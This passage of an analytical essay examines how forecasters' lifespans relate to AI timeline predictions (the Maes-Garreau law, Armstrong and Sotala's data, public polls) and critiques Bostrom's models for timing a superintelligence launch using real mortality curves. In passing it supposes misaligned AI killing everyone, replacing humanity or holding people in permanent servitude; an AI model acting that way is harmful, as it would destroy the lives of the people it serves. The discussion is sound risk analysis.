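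A treatment might also exist without reaching everyone. Another commenter asked how people would earn a living, or keep any political power, once AI did everything better and more cheaply. The author replied that someone who couldn't get the resources to survive would count as having died from AGI. The 35% therefore has to include deaths from destitution as well as extinction, though the model has no separate estimate for destitution.

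### Later attempts

Few later models follow one person through all these stages. The closest, Bostrom's 2026 model, has a death rate before AGI, a chance of catastrophe that falls the later AGI is launched, and a much lower death rate afterwards. But the death rate before launch is constant, so a 25-year-old and a 76-year-old have the same chances. Bostrom does say that the old and the sick should want AGI sooner than the young and healthy.

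His model also has the death rate drop as soon as the launch succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his point that clinical trials would delay medical advances from near-AGI systems. He may expect superintelligence to avoid that delay, but how it would do so matters to people in their seventies, who might not survive a long one.

*Will You Outlive Death?*, an anonymous web calculator from Meaning in the Age of AI, is closer in approach to the 2023 model. It estimates a visitor's chance of living until medicine extends life faster than ageing shortens it. Its inputs include age, sex, health and exercise, and according to the site, age is the most important. That is true when comparing a 76-year-old with a 25-year-old, but the forecast matters more than age when comparing a 25-year-old with a newborn.

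In her essay for the Society of Actuaries, Emily Dave says actuaries should actively decide how to allow for AI when they project lifespans. She mentions capital assessments, which focus on unlikely events, as a place to do this. In the 2023 model, by contrast, an end to ageing is the most likely single outcome for someone born in 2001.

Other writers give odds without a model. *Mourning a life without AI* compares the future to a button with a 60% chance of killing the author and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. In the comments, he puts the chance of superintelligence "within our lifetimes" at about 85%. He also thinks advanced AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. One critic there very roughly estimates a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives in that time and a 5% chance that, once built, it kills everyone within a century. Together,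 these figures give at most a 0.05% chance of dying that way in the next 20 years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand. The two of them would presumably agree on the life table, which gives a 25-year-old American man a 95% chance of living those 20 years if AI doesn't kill him.

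## How lifetimes influence AI timeline forecasts

Any estimate of the share of people alive today who will live to see transformative AI depends on a forecast of when it will arrive, so the share can't be evidence for that forecast. The expected share of 58%, for example, comes from the expert panel's dates, so using it to argue that AI must be fairly close only repeats the panel's opinion. The share could also rise without AI being any closer, for example if a new drug halved death rates.

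Forecasters who hope to live to see transformative AI may predict an earlier date. When a poll asks whether it will arrive "in your lifetime", the answers will depend on respondents' ages.

The bigger risk to the calculation is that forecasters' hopes of living to see transformative AI influence their forecasts. If forecasters were typically 45 and always expected transformative AI around their own 80th birthday, they would always predict that it was 35 years away. About two-thirds of the people alive today will still be alive then, so the calculation would give about two-thirds regardless of progress in AI research.

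### The Maes–Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, stated this suspicion as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007): "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." The point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Joel Garreau, a journalist. Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and she noticed that they expected the technology to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. For a talk in 1993, she collected all the public predictions of mind uploading she could find and compared the dates with the predictors' 70th birthdays. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes, every predicted date matched the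 year the predictor would turn 70. Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this. Garreau suggested that predictions about other technologies follow the same pattern.

Kelly then collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates came before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lives to 100. That is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, especially when the assumed lifespan is so long. He also points out that the average predicted date, 2040, is about when most baby boomers will have died, but a match between averages doesn't show whether each person's prediction varies with their age.

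In the weak form of the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that AI will arrive before they die. In the strong form, which Maes reported, they predict that it will arrive close to when they expect to die.

The strong and weak forms predict different correlations between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI. Suppose forecasters are evenly spread between the ages of 30 and 70 and all expect to live to 80. Under the strong form, a 30-year-old says AI is about 50 years away and a 70-year-old says about ten. If every predicted date falls within five years of the forecaster's 80th birthday, the correlation is about −0.97. Under the weak form, the 30-year-old can choose any date in the next 50 years and the 70-year-old any date in the next ten. If forecasters spread their choices evenly over those ranges, the correlation is about −0.5. If age has no effect on forecasts, the correlation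 is zero.

Simply counting the predictions that fall before the predictor's death doesn't test the weak form, because a 30-year-old who says "30 years" satisfies it without giving any thought to death.

### Testing the law

The main test is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. Few of the forecasters had named one clear date, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a group of experts.

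Sotala first counted how many predictions had AI arriving within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 80. Of the 65 predictions he could check, 31 did and 34 didn't. Some people had made several predictions, and when he kept only the earliest from each person, 19 did and 27 didn't. So the most basic version of the weak form, that most predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, was false in this sample.

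For the strong form, he measured the gap between the predicted date and the expected death for 37 predictions, again with repeat predictions removed:

| Predicted arrival of AI | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 6–20 years before | 9 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6–20 years after | 6 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

The gaps range from 41 years before death to 184 years after. Armstrong's early write-up of the results, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), gave the middle row as 16% of the total and reported no evidence for the law. He acknowledged that people aged about 50 might be slightly more likely to expect AI just within their lifetimes.

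In the published paper's larger sample of 55 predictions, 12 (22%) fall within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala plot the gap between the predicted date and the expected death against the predictor's age, with a horizontal line at zero where the strong form would put every point. The points are widely scattered, even though the plot leaves out predictions more than 30 years from the line. The same cutoff would have removed 12 of the 37 predictions in the earlier list.

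AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a measure that needs no assumption about lifespans, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI, which is −0.017 in a later version of the same database. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but the correlation is close to zero and very far from −0.97.

### How good are these tests?

The tests are enough to reject the strong form as a general rule, but they don't rule out that hopes of living longer have some influence on forecasts.

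The samples are small. If the correlation is based on about 50 predictions (AI Impacts doesn't give the number), the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and +0.25. That range excludes the −0.5 in the example of the weak form, but a milder tendency could easily exist. Correlations are also sensitive to extreme values, so a few people who expect AI in a century or two could hide a pattern among everyone else.

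The assumption that everyone dies at 80 matters much more for the weak form than for the strong one. Of the 37 listed predictions, 16 fall before the predictor's expected death. Raising the assumed lifespan to 85 increases that to 21, a majority, and Kelly's 100 years would make it 26. These counts are approximate because Sotala treated people already over 80 as having no years left. A lifespan of 85 is quite reasonable for someone who has already reached 60, so the count of predictions before death is little evidence either way. The strong form fails under any assumed lifespan from 70 to 85, since none puts more than nine of the 37 predictions within five years of death.

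It is also hard to say how many predictions would fall there by chance. Both 2012 analyses also found that people tend to predict AI about 20 years away. In the paper, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put it 16 to 25 years in the future. A 60-year-old who says "20 years" is predicting AI at age 80. If forecasters were evenly spread from age 30 to 75 and all said "20 years", 24% of the predictions would fall within five years of age 80, compared with 22% in the paper. The slight effect Armstrong noticed in people around 50 could have the same cause.

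A better test would pair each predicted date with the age of a randomly chosen forecaster, count how many dates fall close to that forecaster's expected death, and repeat this thousands of times. If people were taking their own ages into account, the real count would stand out from the shuffled counts. Armstrong and Sotala compare their 22% only with what the law seems to require.

The database also consists of public statements, which aren't a representative sample of opinion. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people are more likely to discuss AI timelines in public if they think the timelines are short. This would overrepresent predicted dates within the speaker's lifetime, so it should have favored the weak form, but the basic count still didn't support it.

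A more basic mismatch is that Kelly's law is about *favorable* predictions, but nobody sorted the database by whether the predictor was looking forward to AI. AI Impacts argues that the supposed motive is a wish to escape death, so the law might hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save a person's life, and still fail for human-level AI. This would reconcile Maes's result with the later ones. Another test of wishful thinking is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

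Forecasters who dread AI provide some evidence on whether lifetimes influence forecasts. The safety leaders' median of 2033 is one of the earliest current forecasts. Hope that AI will rescue them is unlikely to explain it, and their choice of career is a likelier explanation.

But Kelly's second explanation for his law applies to pessimists too. He thinks people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they predict that things will happen in the part of the future they can picture.

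### The error in the 2012 paper

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is that experts and non-experts make the same predictions about AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and both authors agreed with her.

The database had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, but none for whether they were an expert. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The paper apparently counted the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

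The share of predictions that put AGI 10 to 25 years away varied with the predictor's occupation. In figures that Armstrong added to Grace's post, it was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Each group contained very few predictions.

The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which uses the predictor's age and the predicted date, not the misread column. The repeated names are more of a concern. Sotala removed them from his list of 37, but the paper doesn't mention removing them from the 55, so a few people who often talk about AI may have been counted more than once.

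### Newer evidence

Later surveys have far more respondents but rarely connect age with timelines. The 2022 AI Impacts survey of researchers didn't ask for ages, but it did ask how long people had worked in their area of AI, which is a rough substitute. A reader who plotted the answers found little or no correlation between experience and timelines. What correlation there was went against the law, with more experienced researchers expecting AI slightly later.

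The change in the survey's results over time is more informative. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2060 in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, by 2047 in the 2023 round, and by 2042 in the answers from December 2024. The wait for a 50% chance therefore fell from about 45 years in 2016 to about 18 in 2024. For the strong form of the law to explain this, the typical respondent in the latest round would need to have 27 fewer years left to live than the typical respondent in 2016, which is far too large a change. Lifetimes may have some effect on the level of these forecasts, but something else explains why the wait shortened so much.

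The shorter wait also counts against the idea that AI is always the same distance away.

### What "in your lifetime" means to a pollster

When people forecast whether something will happen in their lifetimes, the period they consider depends on their age. Suppose two Americans, aged 25 and 70, both say that human-level AI will probably arrive in their lifetimes. At 2024 death rates, half of 25-year-olds live to about 83 and half of 70-year-olds to about 86. If each has a single date in mind, the 25-year-old's could be as late as 2084, but the 70-year-old's can't be much later than 2042.

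People who agree about when AGI will arrive will also differ on whether they will live to see it, depending on their age. Under the expert panel's forecast, an American man of 25 has a 65% chance of being alive when AGI arrives, and a man of 76 has a 17% chance. If both believe the panel, only the younger man should expect to see it.

If a respondent gives a probability instead of a yes or no, it is possible to work backwards to an arrival date. Let *q* be the chance they give of being alive when AI arrives, *F* the chance that AI arrives within some number of years, and *S* their chance of living that long. They can see AI for certain, at most, if it arrives within that time. If it arrives later, their chance of seeing it is no more than *S*. So *q* can't be greater than *F* + (1 − *F*) × *S*, which rearranges to

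***F* ≥ (*q* − *S*) / (1 − *S*)**

Suppose a 70-year-old American and a 25-year-old American each say they have a 60% chance of living to see transformative AI. The 70-year-old has about a 10% chance of living to 2052, so their answer implies at least a (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 56% chance that AI arrives by then. The 25-year-old has a 10% chance of living to about 2096, so their answer implies at least a 56% chance that AI arrives by that year, 44 years later.

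### Working a real poll

Few polls ask about lifetimes, and the clearest example is from December 2014, shortly after Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. YouGov asked Americans whether scientists would ever develop "full artificial intelligence". According to YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead...*, 78% thought this at least somewhat likely, including 35% who thought it very likely. When asked whether they would be alive to see it, 68% said this was at least somewhat likely, including 21% who said very likely.

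The article doesn't split these answers by age, but they limit what people could have believed about dates. About a quarter of American adults were over 60 at the time. We can take 70 as a typical age for that group and assume that beliefs about AI don't depend on age. Nobody can expect to see AI without expecting it to exist, so at most 78% of any age group should have said yes. If 78% of the younger three-quarters did, they supply 58.5 of the 68 percentage points. The other 9.5 must come from the older quarter, which means 38% of them said yes. At the other extreme, 68% of every age group said yes.

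A 70-year-old in 2014 could expect to live until about 2030. So if "at least somewhat likely" means a better than even chance, between 38% and 68% of Americans in 2014 expected full AI by about 2030.

That would have been a bold forecast in 2014, and the public probably didn't believe it. If only "very likely" counts as a yes, the same steps give 0% to 21%. The poll is therefore consistent with almost nobody expecting AI by 2030 or with two-thirds of the public doing so, depending on what people meant by "somewhat likely".

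A newer poll suggests that "somewhat likely" may mean little more than "possible" to many people. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'...* (2025) reports that 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have said both, but those two futures can't easily both have a better than even chance.

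### Asking about dates instead

Other polls are easier to use because respondents give dates. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 49% of American adults expected expert-level AI within two years and the same percentage expected superhuman AI within five.

The five-year answer is easy to convert into an answer about lifetimes. An 80-year-old American has about a 74% chance of living another five years, so anyone up to that age who expects superhuman AI within five years should also expect to see it. At least 49% of each of these age groups would therefore answer yes to a lifetime question, as would everyone who expects AI later but still within their own lifetime. That second group could be large among the young but must be small among the old. Converting a lifetime answer into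 a five-year answer is much harder, because a 25-year-old who says yes could expect superhuman AI in 2030 or in 2080.

Pollsters sometimes convert forecast dates into lifetimes in their headlines. Public First, a British polling company, headed its UK results with the claim that people no longer see human-level AI "within our lifetimes" as science fiction. The respondents had chosen from ranges of dates, and their average answer was 2030–2039. Most British adults will probably live that long, though those in their nineties probably won't. In another Public First poll, 55% of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s.

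Even when people say when they expect superhuman AI, their answers don't show how likely they think it is. If 49% of people expect it within five years, the public's average estimate of the chance could still be about 35%. This would happen if those 49% each put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at 10%.

The best questions ask directly for the probability that AI will reach a given level within a fixed number of years, which means the same thing to a respondent of 25 as to one of 70. The public survey in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* asked Americans for the chance that machines will outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts (2022) asked researchers about the full automation of labor over the same three periods.

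Analysts usually turn such answers into an arrival distribution by fitting and combining curves, as the organizers of the 2023 survey did. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* warns that this involves several judgement calls. But the expected share can be roughly estimated without a curve. Suppose someone answers 20% for ten years, 40% for twenty and 70% for fifty. That puts 20% on the first ten years, when an average of about 96% of the people alive today will still be living. Another 20% falls in the next ten years, when the average is about 88%, and 30% in the following thirty, when it is about 66%. Multiplying each probability by the average for its period and adding the results gives an expected share of about 57%, plus a little more if some of the remaining 30% falls soon after 2076.

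## How the estimates enter the argument over speeding up or delaying AI

About 63 million of the people now alive die each year. If transformative AI would let people live much longer, delaying it would mean that more people die before they can benefit. But the delay would also save lives if the extra time made AI less likely to kill everyone. Which effect is larger depends partly on how fast the present population is dying.

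The most detailed version of this argument is in Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have used.

### Why a 97% risk can look worth taking

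In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at 1,400 more years. If *x* is the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy as long as

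**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

Correcting the remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 48 lowers this threshold only to 96.6%. The threshold depends far more on the assumed 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. Bostrom also considers a case in which a launch adds only 20 years to the original 40, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to treat, and the threshold falls to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%.

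### How long to wait

His next model allows a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before launch, *p* the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk. The average number of years a person can expect if the launch happens at time *t* is

**(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p* e^(−*rt*)) × 1,400**

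The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting reduces the share still alive but raises the chance that the launch goes well. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m* − 1/1,400) / (*m* + *r*), or now if the risk is already below that.

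Bostrom sets *m* to 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match his 40 years of remaining life. These are some of the best waiting times he finds:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
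| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. A short wait is enough if research makes fast progress. If it makes very little, waiting doesn't reduce the risk enough to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

He then adds three complications. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, compared with about 18 for the 40 years without superintelligence. Life with superintelligence is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, instead of 35 times as much, so people should be more cautious. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

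The second is a better life after the launch. If a year of that life is worth two years of life now, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, because waiting postpones the good years. In the same example, the best choice is then to launch immediately.

The third is risk aversion. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. Bostrom represents this with a formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. At his middle setting, someone would need about a 60% chance of success to take that bet, and the best wait in the example becomes 1.1 years.

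### Fast, then slow

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so his later models have two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards AGI. In the second, they have a system they could deploy but may choose to hold back. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers can first study the system itself, and then to slow as they use up the easier ideas.

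In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, which lasts until the end of the 25% period. By then the risk is about 15%.

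If the decision-maker can also shorten the first phase, it is often best to do so. Safety research is faster once AGI exists, so rushing to that point and then pausing can achieve more safety per year of waiting. In another version, pass-or-fail tests show how dangerous the system is, and the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He doesn't present this as an argument for any particular law, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early to be useful, move the work to military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent.

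### The death rate is too high

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. His timing models use a death rate of 2.5% a year, which for a population of 8.3 billion means about 560,000 deaths a day in the first year.

The models' rate is so high because a constant death rate doesn't reflect how young most people are. None of his appendices includes ages. The closest is a version in which the death rate changes once, when AGI becomes available, but is still the same for everyone.

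The error is largest for short delays, which are the ones he recommends. This table compares his assumption with the survival curve *G*(*t*) for people alive in mid-2026:

| Length of delay | Share who die during it, at 2.5% a year | Share who die during it, on the real curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 8% |
| 20 years | 39% | 17% |
| 50 years | 71% | 52% |

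The present population won't be dying at 2.5% a year until the mid-2070s, when its youngest members will be about 50.

Suppose launching transformative AI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. At an annual death rate of 2.5%, a one-year delay raises life expectancy only if it cuts that risk to about 18%. At actual death rates, cutting it to 19.5% is enough.

This small annual difference can change the best wait by a decade. The figures below for the real curve are new calculations that replace the constant death rate in Bostrom's formulas with *G*(*t*). In each case the risk falls by 10% a year.

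| Model | 20% risk today: his result | 20% risk today: real curve | 50% risk today: his result | 50% risk today: real curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 10 years | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11 years | 11.3 years | 19 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 2 years | 6.7 years | 11 years |

In the first row, with a 20% risk today, waiting ten years instead of launching now lowers life expectancy by about 97 years at his death rate, but raises it by about 90 years on the real curve. The correction matters less in the last row, because most of the reason to hurry there is to get the better life sooner.

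The case for a short pause after AGI holds up better. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause is still 1.3 years on the real mortality curve, ignoring risk aversion. If the risk is 20%, the best pause grows from about four months to about ten. Safety progress slows so sharply after the first 16 months that the death rate has little effect on how long to pause.

Only part of the advice to hurry towards AGI still holds. If the decision-maker can shorten the first phase of this scenario and the risk today is 50%, he finds that the best launch date is about 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. On the real curve, the best launch date is about a year after AGI would otherwise have arrived, and risk aversion would make it even later. If the risk today is 20%, it remains best to launch 3.7 years early.

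All these results leave out any lag before treatments arrive, which would lower the value of an early launch for the oldest people.

### Old and young

Older and younger people have conflicting interests in when AI is launched, which a single best date for the whole population doesn't show. American men aged 76, 51 and 25 (born in 1950, 1975 and 2001) have a 74%, 96% and 99% chance, respectively, of living another six years. Suppose a launch now has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a launch in six years would be safer. If each man cares only about his own life expectancy, the 76-year-old should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk below about 33%, the 51-year-old if it cuts the risk below 48%, and the 25-year-old for almost any reduction.

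Sick people, like the old, want an earlier launch. Bostrom adds people whose lives are going badly for other reasons, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He then considers a prioritarian view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The old and sick are worse off in one sense, because they have few years left, so a prioritarian should want an earlier date than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

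He considers whether people in poor countries break this pattern, since they are younger on average and so might have more years left and more reason to wait. He concludes that they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries, though their youth narrows the gap. The rough figures calculated earlier don't show this gap, with about 42 years left for the average person in Nigeria and 39 in Japan. A prioritarian could still want an early launch for their sake because their lives are harder, but not because they will die sooner.

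The argument also depends on what makes an old person badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life, so one could say that the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom responds with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would keep them alive to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

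That example is an argument against counting only the years a person has already had, but it doesn't refute the more common view that everyone should get a fair chance at about 70 years, after which extra life matters much less. On that view, a risky launch threatens the young with a serious loss and the old with hardly any, and he accepts that the best date would then be significantly later. But he thinks the view appeals to people because of the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

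People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Future generations

Most objections to the paper are that it leaves out future people. If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive now, and a catastrophe would prevent all of those lives.

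Counting future people changes the answer far more than any correction to the death rate. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Thornley imagines a good future in which Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives in all. A one-year delay means about 63 million more deaths. If every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 1.6 billion. When only the present population counted, in the example with a 20% risk, the delay had to lower the risk by about half a percentage point, or one chance in 200.

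Thornley rejects person-affecting views but explains why many people find them attractive. They fit the thought that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for somebody. They also don't require people alive now to make enormous sacrifices for a tiny increase in the chance that strangers will exist. Thornley objects that, in imagined cases where one person splits into two, these views either run into the same kind of problem or stop being truly person-affecting.

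Another reply accepts that the future matters but denies that AI would leave it without intelligent life. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, which could spread through space. The essay still treats replacement as a serious concern. This reply supports speeding up AI only if those AI systems' lives have value, and a reader who doubts that they would have experiences has no reason to count them.

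Bostrom sets future generations aside and says one would need to consider them before deciding which date is best overall. He planned a second analysis including them, but says he might never do it. In online discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible position.

One commenter raised a different problem with counting only people alive now. If the model's result is that waiting three years is best, those alive a year later could run it again and get the same result, so nobody would ever launch. This doesn't happen in the simple timing model, because the risk falls over time and eventually reaches the level at which launching is best. But the people alive in 2036 will include children born since 2026, so they will be younger on average than the survivors of today's population and more willing to wait. If each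 year's population decides again, and about 0.8% of people die each year, the ten-year wait in the first row of the last table becomes about eleven years. Bostrom has a related worry, that the launch could be postponed endlessly because the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

### Averages and acceptable risks

The 1,400 years are an average, which can be high even if most people gain nothing. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment, while the other nine still have 40 years left and face the risk of extinction without any benefit. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the threshold for launching is still a 77% risk of extinction.

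The same weakness applies to death. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A critic in the online discussion pointed out that the model therefore gives the same score to killing 97% of people for certain, to give the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years, as it does to a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous. The critic argued that the second is even worse for anyone who cares at all about what comes later, since under the first the survivors could have children.

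Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which launching AI stops raising life expectancy, not a risk he meant to call acceptable, and that he built the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He also thinks that deliberately killing people could differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. But large risks can be worth taking in the later models too. When they include risk aversion, discounting and a better life after launch, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is low enough to take once it reaches 21%.

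Part of that 21% comes from the exaggerated death rate. Under his formula without risk aversion, the best time to launch in this case is when the risk of killing everyone is about 25%. With the real mortality curve, that risk is still about 17%.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several commenters thought that badly aligned AI, or AI controlled by cruel people, could do something worse, such as trapping people in permanent servitude, which longer lifespans would prolong.

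In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes the angriest case against the paper. He calls its support for speed abhorrent, although he counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. Apart from the omission of future generations, his main complaint is that the paper measures how well people's lives go and not what they want. He expects that ordinary people would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, though one would be fairly easy to run.

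He also objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be a bit excessive, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks it's reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A launch could be good for most people and still be wrong to impose on them, so this objection is separate from the one about preferences, and correcting the death rate doesn't answer it.

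Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since he can answer any objection to the recommendations by saying that they aren't his own and merely follow from the person-affecting view. Bostrom says repeatedly in the paper that he isn't supporting particular policies. But he ends it with a practical slogan, which readers are far more likely to remember than the qualifications.

One of Haggstrom's examples is less damning than it sounds. He notes that the model sometimes favours launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom, but in the basic timing model this happens only if safety research makes no progress at all. If research lowers the risk by even 0.1% a year, waiting 17 years is the better choice.

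### The same people as a reason for caution

Caring only about people alive today can also be a reason to spend money on preventing extinction. The informal 2018 estimate that people had an average of 32.5 years left was part of a calculation to this effect. With 7.6 billion people then alive, extinction would destroy about 247 billion years of life. The calculation assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut this risk to 0.99%.

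The calculation drew its uncertain inputs from ranges and gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health charities but better than much health spending in rich countries. Today's 8.3 billion people have an average of 48 years left, so extinction would destroy about 400 billion years of life. If the calculation uses that figure and nothing else changes, the average cost falls to about $5,700.

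This estimate assumes no life extension, so delaying AI doesn't shorten anyone's life in it. If we added Bostrom's 1,400 years of life, people would lose many years to a delay, but extinction would also be far worse. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then take 14 years from the average person. A one-year delay would take about ten years if the risk is close to zero, and less if it is higher, because fewer people would survive to have the long lifespans. At Bostrom's death rate, the same delay would take up to 34 years. Using the correct death rate therefore makes a large difference to whether the long lifespans support speeding up AI or delaying it.

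The 2018 calculation was for money spent that year. Its author pointed out that the same project would be worth less ten years later to someone who counts only people alive at the start, because some of them would have died by then. The survival curve shows how much less:

| Year of extinction | Share of the present population still alive | Average years they would have had left | Total years of life lost (billions) |
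|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 48 | 400 |
| 2036 | 92% | 42 | 320 |
| 2050 | 79% | 33 | 220 |
| 2076 | 48% | 20 | 80 |

The total years of life remaining to people alive today fall much faster than the number of those people, because the survivors are also older. Preventing extinction in 2050 saves 79% as many of today's people as preventing it now, but only 55% as many years of their lives.

A commenter on a similar calculation for AI assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and supposed that $1 billion of safety research could lower that chance to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, this would save eight million lives on average, at $125 each. But if the catastrophe is equally likely in each of the 50 years, only about 77% of today's people, on average, would still be alive when it happened, which raises the cost to about $160 per life. That is still far below the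 $3,000 to $7,000 the commenter gave for saving a life through a leading malaria charity, although the assumed effect of the research is little more than a guess.

Other person-affecting views also count people who will be born whatever we do. On those views, the value of preventing extinction falls much less over time, because new people replace those who die. Few people would accept the strict version's implication that a bomb set to kill everyone in 150 years would harm nobody who counts, since everyone alive today would already be dead.
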